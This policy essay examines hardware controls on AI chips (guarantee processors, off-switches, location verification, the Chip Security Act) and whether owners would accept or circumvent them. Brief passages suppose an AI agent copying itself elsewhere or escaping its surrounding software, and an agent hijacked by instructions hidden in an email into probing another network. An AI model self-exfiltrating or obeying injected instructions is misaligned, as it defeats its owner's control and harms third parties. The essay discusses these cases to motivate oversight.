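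Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, the result in logic that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find that way. But the argument applies only to a mathematical description of the machine, and real drones have worn motors and fly in gusts of wind. It also doesn't show that anyone can find the proof in time to be useful. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list accurate models of hardware, trustworthy sensors and reliable tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

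### The guarantee processor

A later design no longer requires a proof of every program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, keep records and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

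The owner could use a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, purely for verification. She could then run whatever she liked and prove selected facts about it to others. For example, each chip in a data centre could produce a signed receipt for how much computation it contributed to a new model. The guarantee processors would add up the receipts and report to an outsider only that the total was below an agreed limit.

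The processor could instead enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test. Anyone from the owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set these rules. The device could stop working unless it installed new firmware about every three months, so that owners couldn't avoid a new rule by skipping updates.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

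*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that works only while somebody keeps authorising it. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would be spread across the chip, each controlling an essential part, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data.

Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Once the block has checked the signature, it adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The chip needs new licences to keep running because an owner could easily block a signal that told it to stop.

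A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

Because the off-switch does not examine what the chip is computing, it can stop dangerous work only if the authoriser finds out about it and withholds the next licence. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested a similar chip that needs a steady "drip" of digital tokens, which a regulator could supply to approved projects.

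The following table assumes that a cloud company owns the chips and an AI laboratory rents them.

| Role | Provable contract | FlexHEG | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| User | Laboratory submitting a program and its proof | Laboratory training or running a model | Laboratory using the chip while it has a licence |
| Controller | Whoever sets the specification, within any meta-contract | Anyone from the cloud company to a quorum of states | Whoever holds the licence keys, such as a regulator or several countries |
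| Beneficiary | Mainly the public | The laboratory if the device guards its model, or rivals and the public if it enforces limits | Mainly the public, but also the owner if thieves steal the chips |

### What could engineers build now?

None of the three designs is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms. It rates FlexHEG claims and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is rated "speculative", the lowest rating. The paper does not rate a chip that demands a safety proof for every program.

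Simple attestation is closer to being available, since chips such as the H100 already contain security hardware that can sign reports about their software. But according to Ansari, this protection did not yet extend to work spread over several AI chips, and the largest models train on hundreds or thousands. By one estimate he cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full governance hardware, and it would take another four years for enough of it to reach data centres.

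Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few for a security block, since protection against attacks such as disturbing the chip's voltage needs extra circuitry. Off-switches would probably still be affordable, because blocks twice as large would take up only about 1 percent of the H100. Physical security is a bigger obstacle, because the H100's existing protections were meant for customers sharing a data centre and do not defend the chip against someone who has it on a workbench.

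The controls that governments and companies can use today mostly rely on people. Cloud companies can suspend customers, officials can refuse export licences and inspectors can visit data centres.

### What would an owner gain?

Restrictions on AI chips could protect the chips' owner in ways a printer lock cannot, most clearly against the owner's own AI. A company that lets an AI agent work on its computers does not want the agent to copy itself elsewhere or break into another firm. If the agent gained control of the software around it, a guarantee processor outside that software should still be able to enforce the company's rules.

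Laboratories also face theft. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. A flexHEG could encrypt the weights so that only certain other chips could decrypt them, which would protect a laboratory against burglars and dishonest employees much as disk encryption protects a laptop. An off-switch could also make stolen chips useless, as Activation Lock was supposed to do for iPhones, although the authoriser, rather than the owner, would hold the key.

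The effect on liability is less certain. If an AI system harms someone, signed records could show whether its owner ran the required safety tests, which could help either the owner or the victim. Tegmark and Omohundro want responsibility to rest with the companies that sell and deploy AI, so passing the check would not necessarily excuse an owner in court.

Some owners might also want to restrain themselves to make a promise credible. Two rival laboratories may both prefer to postpone a risky training run, yet each may fear that the other will go ahead secretly. Each could make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, in which it limits its own chips for a fixed period, cannot lift the limit early, and can prove that the limit is in place. If they agreed to renew these commitments well before they expired, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

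The same reasoning applies to countries. In a simple game-theoretic model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement between states could be stable if three conditions hold. Other states must detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75 percent. The participants must also believe that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10 percent, and must not consider winning vastly better than keeping the present balance of power. The model greatly simplifies politics by allowing only two choices and two outcomes, but it shows how a restriction could benefit the party it restrains.

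### What would an owner lose?

The owner would pay for the extra hardware and suffer the consequences of every false refusal, while many of the benefits would go to other people. Tegmark and Omohundro think that safety is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly large amounts of expense". That may be right for humanity, but a particular company could still lose more than it gains, especially if its competitors use ordinary chips.

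The owner would also depend on the controller. If a network failure cut the chips off from the authoriser, they would stop when their licences ran out. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If someone destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys, the chips would never work again. A saboteur could also trigger the tamper protection and make the owner's hardware destroy itself.

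A controller might also abuse its power. Ansari warns that established AI companies could influence the regulator to keep out competitors, and that governments could suppress academic or open-source research. Either could harm owners who never did anything dangerous.

### Four kinds of owner

**A cloud company** owns the chips, but its customers do most of the computing. It could attract more of them if its hardware guaranteed that nobody, including its own staff, could read their data or copy their models. Hardware that blocks unsafe actions would give the company little extra control over its customers, because it can already suspend their accounts. It would mostly give someone else power over the company, and an expired licence could stop all of its customers' work at once.

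**An AI laboratory** probably has the most to gain and the most to lose from such hardware. Its models are worth stealing, and it may want to reassure rivals or governments about its training. But many of the proposed rules would limit large training runs, and a laboratory that changes its software every day would find frequent approvals a burden.

**A foreign buyer** may have to choose between a restricted chip and none. The United States limits exports of AI chips to some countries because it fears that Chinese buyers will obtain them there. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that many buyers in these countries would like to prove their compliance, for example by verifying where their chips are. For these buyers, a restricted chip is clearly better than no chip but worse than an unrestricted one. A licence that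 a foreign government can refuse to renew is much worse for them than a duty to report, which is why Ansari regards remote disablement as politically speculative.

**A person with a home computer** would probably notice very little. Aarne and Petrie think governments could exempt consumer graphics cards. Nobody is likely to train a leading model on thousands of scattered home computers, intelligence agencies would probably detect a company stockpiling the cards, and recalling cards already sold would be impractical.

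A home robot can injure people, most likely its owner or her family, so the owner has an obvious interest in a rule that prevents this. But the robot's chip may not have enough information to apply the rule well. Aarne and Petrie point out that it would be hard for a chip to detect even whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or bombs. The same problem arises when a household robot fetches a bottle of pills, because the danger depends on who wants them and why.

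### The hospital and the security firm

Suppose a regulator requires AI chips to stop any program that searches another organisation's computers for weaknesses. The search can help a defender repair a system or an attacker break into it, and the chip can't detect which of them will use the result. Aarne and Petrie use such searches to show why hardware cannot reliably identify malicious use.

A hospital owns one of these chips and uses an AI agent to arrange appointments. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent starts to probe a university's network, but the chip stops it. The hospital never wanted the agent to do this, so it loses nothing from the block and may avoid a lawsuit.

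A security firm owns an identical chip. A bank has hired the firm and given it written permission to find weaknesses in the bank's systems before criminals do. The chip stops this program too, because it can't read the contract or verify that the permission is genuine. As a result, the firm loses work and the bank's systems remain vulnerable.

Under the adversary test, the rule's adversary is the hospital's hijacked agent in one case and the firm itself in the other. Whether such a chip serves its owner or third parties therefore depends on what the owner wants to do.

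### What an override would remove

If every owner can switch the rule off, the hospital leaves it on and stays protected, as long as neither the agent nor the attacker can operate the switch. The security firm turns it off to do its job, but so does a criminal gang with the same chip. The university then loses the protection it was relying on against such owners.

An override would also undermine the two laboratories' promise. If either could lift its limit at any time, the other would have little reason to hold back. A flexHEG that only verified claims would have the same problem if it included Schoen's owner override, because a laboratory could then sign a false report about how it had trained its model. In such cases the override also harms the owner, who wanted to make a promise that others would believe.

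### Other ways to give owners a say

Owners could set their own rules when the threat is a thief or their own AI. The hospital could ban probing on its chips while the security firm allowed it. The restriction would then be much more like disk encryption, and owners would have good reasons to keep it, but it would do nothing about the gang.

A second possibility is to limit what owners lose if a controller turns against them. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would let a chip continue certain work even if its licence expired. It might allow any program on a small group of chips, or approved AI models with their safeguards on. However, a mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct, because owners could not be forced to update it. Ansari describes another proposal, which would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. This would preserve very little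 of the owner's use, since a job that usually took an hour would take about four days.

Several countries could share control. If a rule needed signatures from all of them, or from a large majority, no single government could easily use the chips against its opponents. Aarne and Petrie also suggest passing everything through two guarantee processors from rival blocs and locking the device if their outputs differ. But under shared control, a country that secretly found a way round the rules could veto the update that would stop it. The hospital and the security firm would also have no direct say if only governments voted.

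Public audits could reassure owners that the hardware contains no hidden functions. The worry is reasonable, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing the design, giving researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and testing a sample of finished chips in detail. If 1,000 chips had been altered, inspectors who tested one chip in every thousand would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Even if an audit shows that a chip follows its published rules, owners may still think the rules are unfair.

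David Dalrymple, who devised flexHEGs, originally wanted owners to have much stronger privacy. In his version, the device would enforce its rules without reporting to anyone, and the authorities would not know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could demand. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this would probably not be feasible at first. A chip cannot detect bad intentions, and nobody could trust the early enclosures without occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

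An appeal would help the security firm most. Tegmark and Omohundro propose ways to amend a contract but no way for an owner to challenge a particular refusal. FlexHEGs could support such appeals, because an authority could sign a particular job as permitted. A reviewer could read the bank's letter, telephone the bank and sign a permit for the firm to probe the bank's network for a week. The reviewer would supply the context that the chip lacks but would also gain considerable power over owners, a risk Aarne and Petrie warn about with any third party in that role. Speed would matter too, as it did for DJI's professional pilots, because a permit that took a month to arrive would be of little use to a security firm.

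## How have chip makers, buyers, governments and the public reacted so far?

Nobody yet sells an AI chip that blocks unsafe programs, so owners have had no chance to accept or reject one. The reactions so far concern two simpler ideas: a kill switch, which could let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, and location verification, which shows roughly where a chip is. Location verification does not block anything by itself, so owners who tolerate it might still resist a chip that blocked their work.

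### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, for sale in China under American export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways around the chip's normal protections. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor but cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also links China's concern to the American tracking proposal.

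In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

A foreign government that can switch off or track a country's computers is an obvious security risk, so the fear was reasonable even without proof. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's output of AI chips within a year. The guidance served both aims, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

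The guidance also came from officials, not from the companies that would have owned the chips. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Bloomberg's Eastland. Some Chinese companies therefore kept buying from a supplier their government had publicly accused, probably because they needed the computing power.

### Nvidia's answer

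Nvidia replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips contained any of these and argued that they never should, because hackers could exploit a kill switch and customers would stop trusting American technology. It compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

Some advocates of kill switches pointed to "find my phone" and remote wiping as models. Nvidia rejected the comparison because those features are optional software under the user's control.

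Nvidia is right that control matters here. Phone locks guard against thieves, while a regulator's kill switch would guard against the chip's owner, so the popularity of phone locks is little reason to expect chip owners to welcome a kill switch.

The contrast is less sharp than Nvidia suggests, because California requires manufacturers to include phone locks and Apple shares control of the locks on its phones. A government could also require AI chips to have a lock that only the owner can use. Such a lock would pass Nvidia's test and help against theft, but it wouldn't stop owners from smuggling or misusing the chips.

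The security argument applies more widely, because if a single authority held the keys to every off-switch, anyone who stole them could disable an enormous number of chips. Shared control of the keys would reduce that risk. Nvidia also treats secret backdoors and publicly announced controls as nearly the same, although outsiders can test a published design and buyers can decide whether to accept it.

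Nvidia had already restricted its customers in 2021, when it put a limit on cryptocurrency mining that they could not control. The limit was much milder than a kill switch because nobody could use it to shut down a card.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in.

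Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip also transmitted the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves could recover it. An officer with a warrant would obtain the halves and use them to decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the escrow. The receiving chip checked the data field meant for the police with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed and make a call that the police could not decrypt.

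Nvidia fairly describes the Clipper chip's flaws as a way for malicious parties to tamper with the system. But Blaze's attack let the phone's user escape the government's control while keeping the encryption; it did not let strangers listen to calls. The Clipper chip is therefore a weaker example than Nvidia implies of a backdoor that criminals used against innocent owners. It is better evidence that a restriction can fail when its designers underestimate the owner.

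In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, 80 percent opposed the Clipper chip once they had been told about it. Two thirds thought protecting the privacy of calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. The poor sales are fairly good evidence that buyers rejected the chip, because they could choose other encryption products, but the phones were also expensive.

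Clipper and a licensed AI chip both require the owner to trust whoever holds the keys. But people who hated Clipper might be less worried about an off-switch, because Clipper exposed private conversations and an off-switch need not reveal what a chip is computing.

### How signal delay locates a chip

Location verification can work without a kill switch or access to the owner's data. The most discussed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

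1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
4. It multiplies the delay by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the message travelled both ways. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a message and receives the reply 6 milliseconds later. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 900 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

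An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a smuggler can't make a distant chip look close unless he extracts its key and puts it in a computer near the server. A congested network may make an honest owner's chip look farther away than it is. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, but a slow reply alone does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

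Satellite positioning would be less suitable because data-centre walls block the signals and smugglers can fake them. The delay method also gives only a rough location, which protects some of the owner's privacy.

Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Transformer cites research suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers, so the network might need fewer new ones.

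But the method can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power from the Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the chip would still pass. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

### Nvidia's own location software

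In December 2025, four months after Nvidia's statement, Reuters reported that the company had a tool of this kind, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The software could estimate which country a chip was in from the time the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia later released it as Fleet Intelligence.

Customers install Nvidia's monitoring program on their servers, and it sends data on temperature, power use, faults and location to an online dashboard. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes the program as open source and unable to disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling because it was optional and smugglers could decline to install it.

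At first, the software was consistent with Nvidia's August statement because it helped owners manage their equipment and they could refuse it, but that changed within a year.

In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gave Nvidia leverage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

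The software is no longer optional for a neocloud in Malaysia, though it still isn't a kill switch. Nvidia had said that two features made "find my phone" acceptable, and one of them was that it is optional. Schoen had warned about this kind of pressure, but in this case the seller applied it.

Nvidia probably changed its policy more in response to political pressure than to customers' wishes, since it announced the change just before its executives were due to testify to Congress. The company says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That figure measures adoption but is weak evidence of acceptance, because some customers presumably like the dashboard while others may have wanted the partner status.

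### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. Democrats co-sponsored it in the House. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the House's version in June. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's bill had stalled. By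 November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China.

That month the bills gained momentum from a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip diversion. The company denied diverting chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the bills with legislators but had not endorsed them.

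On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. He was the last leader whose agreement was needed. The next day Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the three bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was not law, but its chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

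### Does the Act require tracking?

News reports describe the requirement differently. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) mentions "location trackers on some chips", whereas Eastland refers to location tracking or inventory monitoring. This difference matters to owners. The text of the requirement also changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

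| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Methods that count | Feasible forms of location verification | On-site audits or inventories, a trusted company's confirmation that it still has all the chips, signal-delay checks, or other methods that Commerce accepts |
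| Deadline | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year, after a study of feasibility and cost |

The alternatives to electronic checks first appeared in July 2025, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a data centre could satisfy the law by letting an inspector count its chips, if Commerce accepted that method for its region. The June text therefore requires verification but not necessarily tracking. If the final version really has changed little, Eastland's description is the more accurate one.

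The June text covers only chips for data centres abroad, so it would not affect a gamer's graphics card or an American company's own servers. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to the chip for location checks, but that wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. Commerce would have to review the mechanisms within two years and could later demand "enhanced" ones, so a foreign buyer might reasonably worry about future requirements.

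Commerce could also record the location and current user of each chip held by a foreign owner, and require companies to report signs of tampering. It could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer in a country that the US government distrusts might then accept a location check in return for better chips, as Aarne and Petrie predicted.

### Supporters and industry

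Supporters say the Act would stop China's armed forces from obtaining American chips through middlemen. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs to be confident about where its exports go. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a former official who expected the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times. If he is right, each smuggled chip will be worth more to China, and the United States will have more reason to prevent smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that even Huang told senators in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

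In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology group TechNet asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and study their feasibility first. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by an opponent of the Act, still quoted the association in November 2026 as calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

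That objection is now weaker. The June text puts a study before the rules and allows ordinary audits, which are not new. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to use software that can locate chips, so at least one company evidently considers this feasible. A determined smuggler might still be able to defeat the software, and if so, that would be a good reason to revise the method.

The industry's better argument is that buyers who don't trust American AI chips could switch to foreign ones. A former congressman writing in Townhall, who voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

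Those sales do not show that buyers were avoiding tracking, because the Act had not taken effect and American export limits had already kept the best Nvidia chips out of China. Sales in a country whose companies can buy both American and Chinese chips would be a fairer test. Until Chinese chips are nearly as good, though, many buyers there would probably accept a location check, and their purchases would not mean that they liked it.

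The unanimous committee vote is strong evidence that politicians of both parties support verifying the location of exported chips. It is much weaker evidence that they would support restrictions on chips used at home, because verifying exported chips would not require their own constituents to install anything.

### What the polls asked

In a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast". About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow (2026) published the results on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

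Other polls asked about restriction, trust and personal control.

| Poll | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | More people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, but very few wanted to stop AI completely |
| CBS News/YouGov, 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 adults | Two thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI appropriately |
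| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 favoured careful development, but 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress |
| Pew Research Center, published September 2025 | US adults | About 6 in 10 wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives |

None of these findings is about a chip that refuses its owner's instructions. A person who tells AP-NORC that humans must stay in control is probably thinking of large AI companies or of machines that escape supervision, and agreeing requires nothing of her. If the same rule were built into her home computer, she might pay more for it, lose an afternoon when it wrongly blocked her work, or have to ask a stranger for permission to run a program.

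"Human control" also does not specify which humans would be in charge. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025) found that many people want more control for themselves, and a chip controlled by a regulator would take some of that away. Someone could consistently want the government to restrain AI companies but object to any restraint on her own laptop.

Low trust in potential overseers widens the gap. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) shows that most people doubted government policy on AI even without a proposal to give officials power over their devices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* shows no majority for any overseer, and only 11 percent chose the president. A chip must have a particular controller, so it could lose the support of people who favor control but want someone else to have it.

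The polls do not strongly support the Chip Security Act either. Its sponsors talk mostly about beating China, and slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents said competing with China was highly important for AI policy. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, so people's answers seem to depend on how pollsters ask the question.

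A poll on acceptance would have to describe an actual device. Pollsters could ask people to choose between two computers at the same price, one of which refuses certain AI actions, and tell them who sets that computer's rules, how often it would wrongly refuse a lawful job, and whether they could appeal. Varying those details at random, as Bergquist did with taxes, would show which ones mattered most to people.

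## What do these precedents predict about compliance?

An owner will usually leave a restriction alone if removing it would cost her more than she would gain. A simple model separates the costs. Let G be her gain from the action the hardware blocks, C the cost of circumvention, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, and V the value of any services she would lose, such as updates, repairs or access to new chips. She circumvents if

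G > C + pF + V

The penalty counts in proportion to the chance of detection, so a 10 percent chance of a $5,000 fine counts as $500.

For an owner-serving restriction, G is near zero because the hardware blocks things the owner doesn't want to happen. If she switches off disk encryption, she gains no new use of her files, and a thief can now read them. She would keep the encryption even if removing it were free and legal. G rises when a protection interferes with what she wants to do, as the seat-belt interlock did on every trip.

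### A hobbyist and a cloud company

Suppose AI chips refuse to run a kind of program that some owners want to run. Using illustrative numbers, running it would be worth $300 to a hobbyist over the life of one graphics card, while a cloud company with 10,000 chips could earn an extra $2,000 from each, or $20 million in total. At first, each owner would have to work out independently how to remove the restriction. Then somebody publishes a tool that handles most of the steps.

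| | Hobbyist alone | Hobbyist with tool | Company alone | Company with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | $300 | $300 | $20m | $20m |
| Cost of circumvention (C) | $500 | $20 | $1m | $0.1m |
| Detection × penalty (pF) | 1% × $2,000 = $20 | $20 | 30% × $100m = $30m | $30m |
| Services lost (V) | $80 | $80 | $15m | $15m |
| Total cost | $600 | $120 | $46m | $45.1m |
| Choice | Complies | Circumvents | Complies | Complies |

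The tool cuts the hobbyist's total burden by 80 percent but the company's by only 2 percent, because her main obstacle was the difficulty of the job, while the company's is the risk of being found out. Inspectors can visit a data centre, employees can report their employer, and the chip maker knows who its large customers are, but none of this applies to a hobbyist using a card at home.

The company's compliance is still fragile. With the tool available, it would circumvent the restrictions if the chance of detection fell below about 5 percent. If it also had no services to lose, it would circumvent them if the chance fell below about 20 percent.

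A bigger fine could deter the hobbyist, but at a 1 percent chance of detection it would have to exceed $20,000 to outweigh a gain of $300, and few legislators would want to defend a fine that large. Diesel pickups and Nvidia's mining limiter followed the same pattern as the hobbyist's case. A few people did the difficult work, and many owners used the result at little risk.

### Certainty, severity and legitimacy

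In the formula, a 3 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty deters as much as a 30 percent chance of a $100 million one. Research on crime suggests that people respond more to the second. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows this to the certainty of being caught, which he argues deters people more effectively than the severity of what happens afterwards. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishments deter strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain ones do.

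Paternoster and Iovanni discuss Grasmick and Bryjak's earlier hypothesis that harsh penalties deter only when punishment is likely enough to make the threat credible. If so, a large fine might influence the cloud company but have almost no effect on the hobbyist. Much of this research concerns crimes by individuals, though, and a company with lawyers and accountants may behave more as the formula predicts.

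The formula also leaves out conscience. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler found that people obey mainly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. They reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated their obedience. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) identify two parts of legitimacy: a sense of obligation to obey, and trust and confidence in the authorities. They warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to a rule.

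A sense of obligation deters circumvention as an added monetary cost would. With the shared tool, the hobbyist gains $300 at a cost of $120, so she would still comply if breaking the rule troubled her as much as losing $180. False refusals make her less likely to comply because they give her more to gain from breaking the rule and less respect for whoever set it.

Legitimacy probably improves compliance least across borders. A company in Shenzhen has little reason to feel bound by an American export rule, and reselling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

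### How many AI chips have smugglers taken to China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling of these chips is useful evidence of how people behave when the gain is large and detection is uncertain, although a smuggler breaks a rule about where a chip may go and doesn't need to disable anything inside it.

Court cases provide the firmest figures on smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, which is not itself a defendant. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment describes $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of servers diverted to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports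 that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty to four counts. His plea leaves little doubt that a scheme existed but doesn't settle how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

Other cases rest on weaker evidence so far. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces an indictment of a technology company's owner, but prosecutors still have to prove the charges. Tom's Hardware also mentions an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. That is far less than the amounts in the indictments, probably because few smugglers leave a clear trail in trade records.

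To estimate total smuggling, researchers have to guess how much has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The table compares this with a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Figures are medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

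| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
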